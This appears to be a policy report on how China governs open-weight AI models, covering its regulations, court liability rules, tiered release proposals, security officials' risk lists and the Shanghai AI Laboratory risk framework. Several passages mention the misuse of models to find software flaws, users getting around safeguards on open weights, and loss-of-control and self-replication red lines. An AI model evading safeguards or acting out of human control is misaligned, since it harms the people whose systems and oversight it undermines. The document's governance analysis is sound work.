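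Some evidence suggests that the line on open source influenced Alibaba. The company had kept the weights of Qwen3.7 private, but two days after the speech it announced that Qwen3.8 would be open. The Strategist describes Xi's call for openness as the likely reason. However, Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before the speech and promised to publish it, which gave Alibaba a commercial reason to do the same.

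The chair's statement from the conference also suggests the speech wasn't an order to publish models. It describes an open-source ecosystem as an important path to inclusive development, but asks governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that Beijing wasn't ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies could publish.

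Official statements since then have continued to pair openness with security. A week after the speech, China hosted an AI forum for APEC, the group of Pacific Rim economies. The forum's declaration, 中国网信网's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), encourages support for open-source models with "strong security assurance". The United States also belongs to APEC, so the wording is a compromise and only weak evidence of what Beijing would have written alone.

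In November the organisers of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen put "open source" at the centre of the summit's theme for the first time, according to 新华网's *从这场乌镇对话，读懂构建AI开源生态关键词* (2026). Wang Jian, director of the state-backed research institute Zhejiang Lab, chaired a discussion there and said that openness requires AI that people can trust, control and govern.

As of the summer of 2026, Beijing had allowed the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, although it had the power to stop them. Webster infers that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. They could reach a different judgement about a more capable model.

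### Why officials value open source

For years, Chinese officials' main worry about open source was dependence on Americans. A 2019 article in *Qiushi*, cited by the newsletter chinapolicy, warned that Meta and Google had built PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software most AI developers rely on. A 2021 article complained that Google designs its chips and software to suit each other, an advantage no outsider can match. Sanctions could also cut Chinese programmers off from updates on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site.

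China has been building substitutes for American AI tools and platforms. Baidu and Huawei each offer an alternative to PyTorch and TensorFlow, but each alternative has a share of only about 11% among Chinese developers, compared with 64% for the two American tools together. ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, holds around 170,000, compared with more than two million on Hugging Face, its American counterpart. The OpenAtom Foundation, which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded in 2020 with MIIT's backing, supports Chinese open-source projects and helps write standards for them.

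DeepSeek's success gave officials and their advisers a more positive argument for open models. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wrote in *Qiushi* in February 2025 that DeepSeek was popular because developers could adapt its models without paying the full cost of training their own. That September, Gou Husheng, who runs a state-owned engineering consultancy, credited Chinese open models with breaking an American monopoly. Gou warned against both "slamming the brakes" out of fear and "flooring the accelerator" for the sake of innovation.

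The government's adoption targets strengthen the case for cheap models. The 2025 AI+ plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A factory or a county hospital can adopt AI faster if it can download a good model for free. But the targets don't require frontier models to be open, and a cheap closed service or a small open model would count just as much. The plan also encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects.

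### How the rules apply to an open-weight model

The main regulation is the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Whether the Measures apply therefore depends on how someone uses a model, regardless of whether its weights are public.

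Providers of public generative AI services must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch if the service could shape opinion or mobilise people. Other parts of the product may need separate filings. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) gives the example of a product that combines generative AI with search and ranking algorithms. The provider files the generative part under one procedure and the two algorithms under another. By the end of 2025, according to chinapolicy, providers had filed 748 generative AI services and registered 435 applications. Registration is a lighter procedure for products that use a model someone else has already filed.

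A hospital in Chengdu that downloads an open Qwen model to summarise its own records would have nothing to file under the measures because it offers no public service, although it must still obey the laws on patients' data. A startup that uses the same weights to run a public chatbot would have to deal with the CAC. A developer that only posted the weights and ran no service in China would apparently have nothing to file. However, the measures have no separate rule for open weights, so a regulator might interpret them more broadly.

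Most of the well-known developers also run public chatbots or sell API access in China, so they have to satisfy the CAC anyway. But at that stage the CAC is mainly concerned with what the service will tell its users. A model that was excellent at finding flaws in foreign banks' software could still pass the CAC's content tests.

The CAC also has some power over sites that distribute models. Its recurring enforcement campaigns, called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), began as clean-ups of online content and now extend to open-source communities. A site can face penalties if it fails to verify its users' identities, plan for emergencies or promptly remove problematic models and data sets. This gives officials a way to get a model taken down from ModelScope, though not from Hugging Face.

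A voluntary standard that took effect in March 2025 sets out how open-source licences are structured and which are compatible, so that buyers can tell what obligations come with a piece of software. A second, still in draft when chinapolicy described it, covers platforms that host open models. Its drafting group includes OpenAtom and Alibaba Cloud, a large publisher of open models.

The CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework, which guides developers and regulators but creates no licensing system, covers a wider range of risks. The first version, from 2024, warned that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to every model built on it. Version 2.0, from 2025, sorts risks by source. Some are inherent in the technology, such as defective algorithms or poor training data. Others arise when people put AI into networks and services. The last are the knock-on effects of misuse, where the framework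 mentions possible "catastrophic risks". Xi used the same vocabulary in July when he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks".

China Daily reports that a 2026 guideline also encourages open access to models, tools and evaluation benchmarks, and calls for better security in the open-source ecosystem. An official could cite texts like these to justify stopping a release, but they contain no test that a model must pass before a company publishes it.

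### Who is liable for a downloaded model?

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, one of which protects open-source developers. IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes the provisions as a national benchmark for subjects ranging from personality rights to autonomous vehicles.

Huxiu published the text of that provision with an analysis by the lawyer You Yunting. If someone infringes another person's rights using "some code modules" needed for AI software, a court may find that the modules' developer isn't liable, provided the developer gave them away and publicly explained what they do and what security risks they carry. More generally, judges should weigh the type of licence, any restrictions in it, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed.

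This protection would help a developer like Z.ai, but it has limits. Judges "may" grant it, so they can also refuse. It deals with civil claims and wouldn't stop a regulator from punishing a company. It is also unclear whether weights count as "code modules". *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, describes code as a set of definite logical instructions and weights as a matrix of numbers that represents a probability distribution. A programmer can therefore describe what a piece of code does much more exactly than anyone can describe what a large model might do.

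The requirement that the software be free could also be hard to apply. If a cloud company paid Moonshot a share of its revenue from Kimi K3, and one of the cloud company's customers used the model to defame someone, a court would have to decide whether Moonshot had provided the model for free.

A review by You concluded that the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B might not be enough, because they disclaim liability but do not describe the model's functions or risks. It recommends that developers state the intended uses, known limitations, possible harms and prohibited purposes, and provide a way to report vulnerabilities. The review may exaggerate the problem, because developers often publish such information in the technical report or on the download page, and a court might accept it there.

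A group of scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023, translated by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It proposed a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit, even for research and development.

Version 2.0, from 2024, kept the list but treated open source more leniently. Anyone who gave away some of the code modules for AI development, and clearly disclosed their functions and risks, would bear no liability. Anyone who gave away a whole AI system could have their liability reduced or waived if they showed that they had safety measures and a compliance system that met national standards. The court's provision is very close to the rule on code modules, but it has no separate rule for people who publish a complete system, as DeepSeek and Moonshot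 do. Global Times reported that Version 2.0 also proposed open-source communities and guidelines for companies.

A rival group of scholars published its own draft in March 2024, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). The draft's opening article lists technological innovation first among the law's purposes, followed by the health of the industry, regulation and national security. The model law's opening article lists regulation first, then sovereignty, development and security. The drafts differ in emphasis, but both groups wanted growth and control.

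A later academic proposal, summarised by MLex, recommends clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models, which would help a developer accused of copying books or images to train its model. It also recommends a stronger safe harbour for companies that provide generative AI services, which would help a company hosting a chatbot when a user gets the chatbot to produce infringing material. An open-weight developer that runs no service would benefit from the fair-use change but probably not from the safe harbour.

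### Does publication add risk?

Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, is one of the main advocates of lighter rules. In 2025 he argued that regulators shouldn't apply the same rules to open models as to closed ones. He thinks open communities produce their own controls, because outsiders find vulnerabilities sooner and safety researchers can see more. He would sort open-source AI by risk and divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users.

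Fu and two co-authors (2026) went further in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究*, arguing that open-source AI has created no "incremental risk". On this view, a regulator should ask what danger publishing a model adds to what already exists. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed chatbot or a search engine, restricting downloads achieves little.

Liu Dayiheng, a colleague of Fu's who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, disagrees. He said at Wuzhen in November that open models do have extra safety problems. In *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, a report for China Youth Daily, 贾 (2026) cites Liu's reasons that developers can't recall open weights and that users can get around the built-in safeguards. Liu still favours publishing the weights because it lets more researchers study a model's safety and gives defenders a tool against cyberattacks.

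Fu and Liu may disagree less than they seem to. Fu was writing about the net effect of open-source AI by February 2026, while Liu was describing particular weaknesses of open models, which their benefits might outweigh. But a regulator would still have to decide whether publication adds risk, such as by making mistakes permanent, because a special review of open models before release makes sense only if it does.

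Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, defended openness differently on the same panel. He wants artificial general intelligence to arrive as soon as possible and thinks developers who close their models delay the benefits for everyone else. He accepted that open models carry risks but said closed ones do too, and that many companies now analyse their models or limit the capabilities they release openly. Wanting artificial general intelligence as soon as possible is nearly the opposite of supporting a limit on development, but Gao was comfortable with companies setting their own limits on release.

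### The three-tier proposal

In May 2026 Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on regulating open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes what the participants proposed. The last column below classifies their plan by kind of restriction.

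| What a developer wants to publish | Proposed rule | What this would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Basic open-source tools | A simple filing | Very little |
| More advanced technologies | A security review | Release, if the reviewers can refuse |
| The most sensitive frontier models | No public release, or domestic use only | Release, foreign access or both |

At present, a company files when it wants to offer a service to the Chinese public. Under the roundtable's plan, it would have to file or face a review if it wanted to publish the technology, so a developer that only posts weights and runs no chatbot would come under supervision for the first time.

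A "domestic use only" restriction would in practice rule out open weights, since anyone who downloads them in China can send them abroad. The developer would have to host the model itself or give the weights only to organisations it trusts.

Reuters' account doesn't give the thresholds, which would determine how strict the system was. Most releases might continue as before if officials reserved the top tier for models that could independently break into power grids, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would have to stop publishing their flagship models if the tier included any model near the frontier. The choice of reviewer would also matter, since the CAC and the MSS might look for different things.

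The journal's connection to the court gives the proposal some prominence, but it was still only the participants' suggestion. When the court issued its own provisions in September, it gave open-source developers some protection from lawsuits and didn't adopt the tiers. The two ideas are compatible, because China could forbid the publication of a few models and protect the developers of the rest from liability.

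At Wuzhen, Liu Dayiheng responded to a general suggestion that China restrict access to the strongest models, allow conditional access to the middle group and leave the weakest unrestricted. He called this kind of approach flawed, arguing that people may be underestimating what today's models can do. Better methods of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training, might unlock abilities years from now that no one detected at release. He would look for solutions outside the model, such as laws and industry norms.

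The objection is a strong one against any system that relies on a single test, but it doesn't clearly favour open release. If a model that looks harmless could become dangerous in 2029, and nobody can recall it, a cautious regulator might put more models in the top tier. Liu's alternative, a law against misuse, is also incomplete. It would deter people whom the Chinese police can reach, but many Qwen users live outside China. Still, Liu was more direct about tiered access than the companies have been in their formal statements.

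### Where the national AI law stands

China has no single law on AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a system in which general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information sit above administrative measures and technical standards. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article that supports AI research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. The amendment has no special rules for open weights.

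The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both included an AI law among the bills it was preparing for the national legislature, but the 2025 plan left it out. Geopolitechs reports that Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other members of the legislature still proposed a comprehensive AI law, and that the legislature's website reposted an article about it.

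By June 2026, drafting an AI law was back on the agenda. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, notes that China has clearly committed itself to more research on AI legislation and will move towards drafting. This is still an early stage. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium with contributors from both main drafting groups, the editors wrote that most academics wanted to speed up legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

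The Hong Kong essay argues against building the law around a list of dangers, because such a list treats very different systems as equally risky. It proposes that regulators ask whether a system has enough judgement for its power and the job people give it. Under this test, a strong model with poor judgement could be acceptable for checking spelling but not for running a railway. The test works best when someone knows how the system will be used, and developers who publish a model's weights usually don't know this.

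## What do security officials and security companies want controlled?

China's security officials want closer supervision of how people use AI and want China to build more of it. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in his September 2026 essay, and open-weight models were not among them. Security companies mostly ask for stronger defences, which they sell. The release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, gave both groups reason to want a Chinese equivalent and to restrict who can use it.

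### Chen Yixin's six risks

The essay appeared on 13 September in the magazine of the CAC, the internet regulator, and Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reprinted its opening. Chen began with what Xi has said about AI, including the principle that innovation is "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (English version by Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). On this view AI has to meet a minimum standard of security, but the principle doesn't set the level of that standard.

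Chen then gave his six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026) sets out in this order:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict at low cost.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws and links them into attacks automatically, so attackers need less skill and money to threaten China's critical infrastructure.
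3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export controls, industry standards and "closed-source ecosystems" to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen bias, it's hard to assign blame for automated decisions, and the law lags behind.
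6. **War.** Whoever has the better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking will control the battlefield.

The order fits the job of Chen's ministry. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, describes "political security" as a prominent part of the ministry's work under Xi. The ministry also monitors dissidents and ethnic and religious minorities inside China, perhaps because the leadership believes foreigners support them. Chen applied similar reasoning to his first risk, blaming the rumours on "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives.

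He had similar worries before Chinese open models became famous. Liu Zhen's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* reports that, in an earlier essay for the same magazine, he called online rumours the most prevalent hazard and warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change what a population believes. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a November 2023 article on AI from his ministry that covered data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military risks. Most of the September list was therefore familiar, but the American models he named in it were new.

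Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework one day after the essay came out. The new version concentrates on AI agents and robots and treats loss of control as a core risk. Nearly all the dangers Chen describes come from people, usually foreign ones, who use AI on purpose, while the CAC's framework also covers systems that go wrong by themselves.

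### What Chen said about openness

Open source comes up twice in the six risks. Under spying and leaks, Chen criticised open-source agent tools such as "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a person's computer. He said that outsiders could take over the permissions users give such tools, and that the tools could leak private information. His complaint is about software that people install, and OpenClaw works with closed models as well as open ones, so a ban on publishing weights wouldn't fix the problem. Better default settings and limits on what the agent may access would help more.

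The other mention is Chen's complaint about closed ecosystems abroad, in which he favored openness. He also called AI an "international public good" and wanted it to help poorer countries catch up. Martin connects these remarks with the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, and reads Chen as presenting China as the open alternative to a Western monopoly. That's a reasonable interpretation, but Chen was complaining about foreign restrictions and didn't say that Chinese companies should keep publishing their best models.

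His proposals don't settle the matter either. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he asked for better coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to give early warning of risks, and more research into chips and basic software. He also wanted faster work on laws covering the research, development, application and oversight of AI.

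Two of these could eventually affect open models. A security review might be required before a company launches a chatbot, as it is now, or before it posts weights for download. A law covering research and development would apply more broadly than the 2023 generative AI rules, which exempt developers who offer no service to the Chinese public. But officials would still have to work out these details, and in the same passage Chen supported the "open sharing of achievements" between countries.

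Some news coverage made the essay sound like part of an argument about slowing down. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) put Chen's warnings next to Beijing's dismissal of American proposals, which was in the news the same week. The two positions are compatible, since Chen wanted more Chinese research as well as more supervision.

### The reaction to Mythos

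Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. *Model Panic*, a defence of open models by the American think tank R Street, reports that Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, two widely used pieces of free software. Anthropic at first kept Mythos from the public and shared it with selected companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

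No Chinese company was on the list of partners. One Chinese security veteran who read Anthropic's safety report on the model compared his profession to people sharpening swords while the other side brings out a Gatling gun.

Chen cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattack and defence had entered a new phase, in which AI is used against AI. He said that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk and carry out complicated attacks automatically. Martin points out that Chen didn't claim anyone had used either model against China. Western governments had similar fears. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. By mid-September reported vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

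Chen also left out China's own hacking. A few days before his essay, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to look for vulnerabilities and had found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Earlier in the year, Recorded Future News reported on leaked documents that appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Beijing routinely denies carrying out such operations. If the documents are genuine, parts of the Chinese state could use a model like Mythos for attack as well as defence.

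Mythos also helped Chinese security companies' business. A reader who follows Chinese coverage of AI security wrote in a comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, that Chinese power companies, banks and government offices couldn't get what Anthropic's partners were getting, so local vendors began to present themselves as the domestic substitute. This is one reader's impression, but the vendors had a clear incentive to do so.

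### Why someone might want a stronger model and a locked one

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model that can find 500 serious flaws in the software that runs Sichuan's power grid. The grid's engineers would want that model as soon as possible, because a foreign agency with Mythos may already be looking for the same flaws. The engineers might need six months to fix them all. If the developer published the weights on the first day, anyone with enough hardware could also find the flaws and exploit them before the engineers fixed them.

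The engineers therefore have good reason to oppose limits on developing a model but support limits on releasing it. They'd also want to limit foreign access, at least until they had finished the repairs. Someone who argues that China needs its own Mythos can thus ask for both faster training and tighter secrecy. Someone who cared only about winning foreign customers would want the faster training without the secrecy.

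Secrecy is harder to justify if attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. R Street asks whether restricting access controls a dangerous capability or only decides who can get it easily. A Chinese release limit would make little difference to the American government, which can use American models. It might make more difference to a criminal gang that has no access to Mythos and is waiting for a free substitute. Restricting a Chinese model would therefore protect the grid mainly from weaker attackers, and the engineers would still need to use the model quickly to protect themselves from the strongest ones.

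Secrecy also hurts defenders. A national grid company could probably get permission to use a locked model, but a county hospital or a small software firm might not. Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba defended open weights as a tool against cyberattacks, an argument that applies to these smaller defenders. One compromise would be to give defenders early access and publish the model after the most important repairs. This would require deciding in advance who counts as a defender and how long the delay should last.

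ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines what could happen if Z.ai published a very powerful model called GLM 6. In the story, Chinese officials are torn between their AI ambitions and domestic security, and do not signal a crackdown. The Americans complain but decide it would be silly to ban a file that people can share freely. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of what officials have decided, but it describes a choice they may face.

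### What the security industry asks for

Qi Xiangdong chairs Qi-Anxin, a large Chinese cybersecurity company, and sits on the national political advisory body. In March 2026 he told the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) that innovation won't progress far without security, and that AI needs safeguards from the start. He wanted companies to build protection into every stage of an AI product's life, set clear rules on permissions and content, and use AI to counter AI threats so that defence stays ahead.

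Most of Qi's examples were about robots. An attacker could poison the data a robot learns from, break in through its cloud connection, or hijack its signal from nearby. Qi recommended specialised protection and testing, which his company, Qi-Anxin, provides. He may well be right about the danger, but Qi-Anxin would also benefit if customers agreed with him.

At the national cybersecurity week in September, Zhang Long, a vice-president of Qi's company, made a similar proposal. He described a defence system in which one layer of AI analyses threats, a second decides what to do and a third carries it out within seconds. This would need better models, so a company selling it has no obvious interest in a pause. Yun Xiaochun, chief scientist at the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory, made a suggestion at the same event that comes closer to a check on open source. He said that developers should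 complete security checks while they are building with open-source components, and shouldn't wait for trouble. People's Daily Online's *拥抱智能变革 守护身边的网络安全* (2026) quotes him as saying that one inspection isn't enough, because people keep changing how AI systems are configured.

Yun was talking about the supply chain, meaning all the software, data and models that go into a finished product. A bank that follows his advice would test an open model before building a customer service system on it and monitor the system afterwards, but the developer could still publish the model. His remarks would support a release limit only if officials made the checks compulsory for whoever uploads the weights and could refuse permission to release them.

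### What is known about the military's view

Evidence about the People's Liberation Army is thinner and mostly indirect. Chen runs a civilian ministry, but he has written about military AI twice in 2026. In April he published an essay in *Qiushi* on threats to China in general, which described military AI as an important part of great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). Trivium China thinks the war between the United States, Israel and Iran had alarmed Beijing (*China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026). In September Chen cited that war as an example, saying AI had helped with intelligence, decisions and choosing targets, and was moving from a supporting role to a leading one.

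Zhu Qichao, a scholar at the military's National University of Defense Technology, has written more directly about using AI for national security. His *AI Empowerment of National Security* quotes Xi's instruction to "face the gaps squarely" and redouble efforts on AI. Chen quoted a later part of the same instruction, in which Xi also asks for better regulation, so both men could find support in it for their own priorities.

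Neither man asked for a limit on how capable AI may become. If officers share the belief that better algorithms win battles, they have a strong reason to oppose a development limit that applies only to China. They'd have less reason to object to a release limit, because the military could still use models that the public can't download. They might even favor a foreign-access limit, since it could keep useful technology from an opponent. These are inferences from an army's interests, and they don't establish what Chinese commanders have told the leadership.

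### Four fears and the restrictions that fit them

People who talk about a security risk from open models may mean very different kinds of events. The table gives one example of each kind and shows what a restriction could and couldn't do about it.

| Fear | Example | Restriction that would help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political unrest | A group abroad floods Chinese apps with fake videos | Content control | The group's own tools, which are outside China's reach |
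| Foreign attack | A foreign agency uses a Chinese model to break into a Chinese power grid | Release limit and foreign-access limit | Attacks with American models |
| Leakage of technology | A competitor abroad studies a Chinese model to improve its own | Foreign-access limit that also covers public downloads | Know-how that spreads through papers and staff |
| Criminal misuse | A gang uses a downloaded model to write malware | Release limit on the most capable models | Models that the gang has already downloaded |

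The third column omits a development limit because one adopted by China alone would do little about any of these examples. It would prevent future Chinese models from becoming more useful to attackers, but it would also deprive China's defenders of those models. An agreement that also bound the United States would appeal more to someone who fears foreign attack, provided that China could verify American compliance.

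Chen gave the most space to political unrest and foreign attack, although his example of foreign attack involved American models, which Chinese restrictions on publishing would not affect. He also worried about leaks, mainly of data. If a clerk in a government office pastes a confidential report into an American chatbot, officials can respond by blocking the chatbot or punishing the clerk. An open-weight model can help prevent such leaks because the office can run it on its own computers, so the report never leaves the building. When Chen discussed technology, he complained that other countries were keeping theirs from China.

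Chinese police have dealt with some criminal misuse through content rules. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes ten cases of AI-made rumours that the Ministry of Public Security published on 24 November 2026. To gain more followers, a man named Ma made a video of the glass-bottom bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing as people fled, and a man named Han posted fake pictures of himself in police uniform. The police took criminal measures against Ma. Stopping people like him doesn't require limiting frontier models, since making a fake video takes a much less capable model than attacking a power grid does.

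### Does surveillance already deal with the political risk?

Webster doubts the common prediction among foreign observers that Beijing will close its models once it sees that dissidents could use them. People in China have to verify their identity several times to get online and post on the big platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used AI to reach a large audience. A dissident might be able to run an uncensored model in private, but would still need to get its output past the platforms. Webster also argues that if discontent became too widespread for the police to contain, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

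AI is also strengthening censorship. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system in which both the state and private companies use powerful AI to control speech. At the September cybersecurity week, a Baidu representative said that the older mix of keyword searches, small models and human reviewers adapted too slowly, and that newer AI could interpret text, pictures and intentions together.

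The best reply is that surveillance often works too late. Ma's bridge video had already caused public panic by the time the police acted. A false report of a bank failure or a poisoned water supply could do much more damage within hours, even if the police found its author the same day. Weber (2025) adds in *China’s AI-Powered Surveillance State* that people remain inventive and unpredictable under surveillance, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship. The people who write the rumours might also live abroad, as Chen assumes many do, where the Chinese police can identify them but not easily arrest them.

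This reply shows that some political risk remains, but it's a weak argument for closing frontier models. Someone who wants to spread a rumour doesn't need a model that costs millions of dollars to run, because small open models can already write thousands of convincing posts. A new release limit wouldn't remove the copies people already have, and foreign groups can also use American models. Faster detection on Chinese platforms would do more against Ma's video, or a worse one, than keeping the next DeepSeek model private.

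Webster thinks cyberattacks are a more likely reason for Beijing to tighten control. The authorities can watch what people post on Chinese platforms, but an attacker overseas can download a model and prepare in private, so the authorities may not know about an attack until it happens.

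## What do Chinese scientists and safety researchers ask for?

Chinese safety researchers mostly want developers to test powerful models for specific dangers, hold back those that fail, and report accidents. Few of the best-known researchers have asked for a slowdown, and some of the country's most senior AI scientists oppose one. Safety researchers generally accept open weights, although some would delay or withhold publication of a model if it were dangerous enough.

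### Who works on catastrophic risk?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, builds AI models and studies how they could cause a catastrophe. Its safety work follows a principle it calls the "AI-45° Law". The name refers to a 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety, which represents equal progress in both. The laboratory wants AI development to stay near that line. Its technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calls this the co-evolution of capability and safety. The principle doesn't specify what a developer should do once capability gets ahead, for example whether to spend more on safety or slow down until safety catches up.

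The laboratory's main partner in this work is Concordia AI, which also wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai. Another group works under Zeng Yi at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In 2023 Zeng signed a one-sentence international statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His group has since built its own set of tests for frontier risks, presented in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

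Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, has gone further than most in backing limits on AI development. In March 2024 he and other Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025 Yao signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Companies could still train new Qwen or DeepSeek models that fell short of superintelligence.

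*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that profiles several of these scientists, argues that such statements have mainly affected opinion inside China. The scientists are among the most prominent experts on what AI could do to society that an interested Chinese reader will have come across. Some foreigners suspect them of trying to persuade Western companies to slow down while China catches up, but this would be a very ineffective way to do it.

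Some of these thinkers also helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. The association's name pairs safety with development, much as Xi's speeches do. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, welcomed a shift in the government's aims from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

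All of these people are prominent, and many run institutes or advise officials, so their signatures are poor evidence of what an ordinary engineer at Alibaba or a young researcher in Wuhan thinks about a slowdown.

### How do the yellow and red lines work?

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. They issued version 2.0 a year later. The framework uses red lines to mark outcomes that they consider unacceptable, and yellow lines as early warnings that a model is getting close to one. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

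*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced the yellow line as a proposed addition to the safety policies of American companies such as Anthropic. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous checks, even if they weren't yet dangerous enough to cross a red line.

Suppose a company in Hefei has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. The company first identifies how the model could contribute to a disaster, such as by helping someone with a little laboratory training produce a dangerous virus, and then looks up the relevant red line. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one from the first version of the framework: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

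The company can't safely measure that outcome directly, so it tests for abilities that would make the outcome more likely. The framework suggests WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers research skills such as interpreting figures and laboratory protocols. The company also considers who might misuse the model and under what conditions they could access it. A high score matters more if anyone can use the model than if only twenty vetted scientists can.

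The company uses all this to place the model in one of three zones. The table is based on Tse and colleagues' rules for models in general and for open weights in particular.

| Zone | If the company hosts the model | If it wants to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Launch with standard safety measures | Publish, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and get authorisation; check customers' identities, filter requests and answers, and oversee how they use the model | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
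| Red | Restrict deployment and, if necessary, further development | Suspend or postpone publication and evaluate again |

After a red result, the company can reduce the risk and repeat the tests until the result is acceptable. In Hefei, this might mean removing hazardous biology papers from the training data and retraining the model. The remaining steps are organisational and include deciding who can approve a release, keeping records and updating the tests as models improve.

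The red zone sets a kind of development limit, since a company that followed the framework might have to stop improving a model that reached it. Until then, the company may train as quickly as it likes. The company itself judges whether a model has reached the red zone, and the laboratory can't force anyone to comply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* records that when the laboratory tested existing models in 2025, it put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion, which placed no obligation on the companies that had made them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since updated the analysis for newer models under the same title.

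### What changes when a developer publishes the weights?

The second column of the table relies on the company controlling how users access the model, which it can't do once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter standard for open models, under which a model that is acceptable to host could be too dangerous to publish. They leave it to the developer to judge how much stricter the standard should be.

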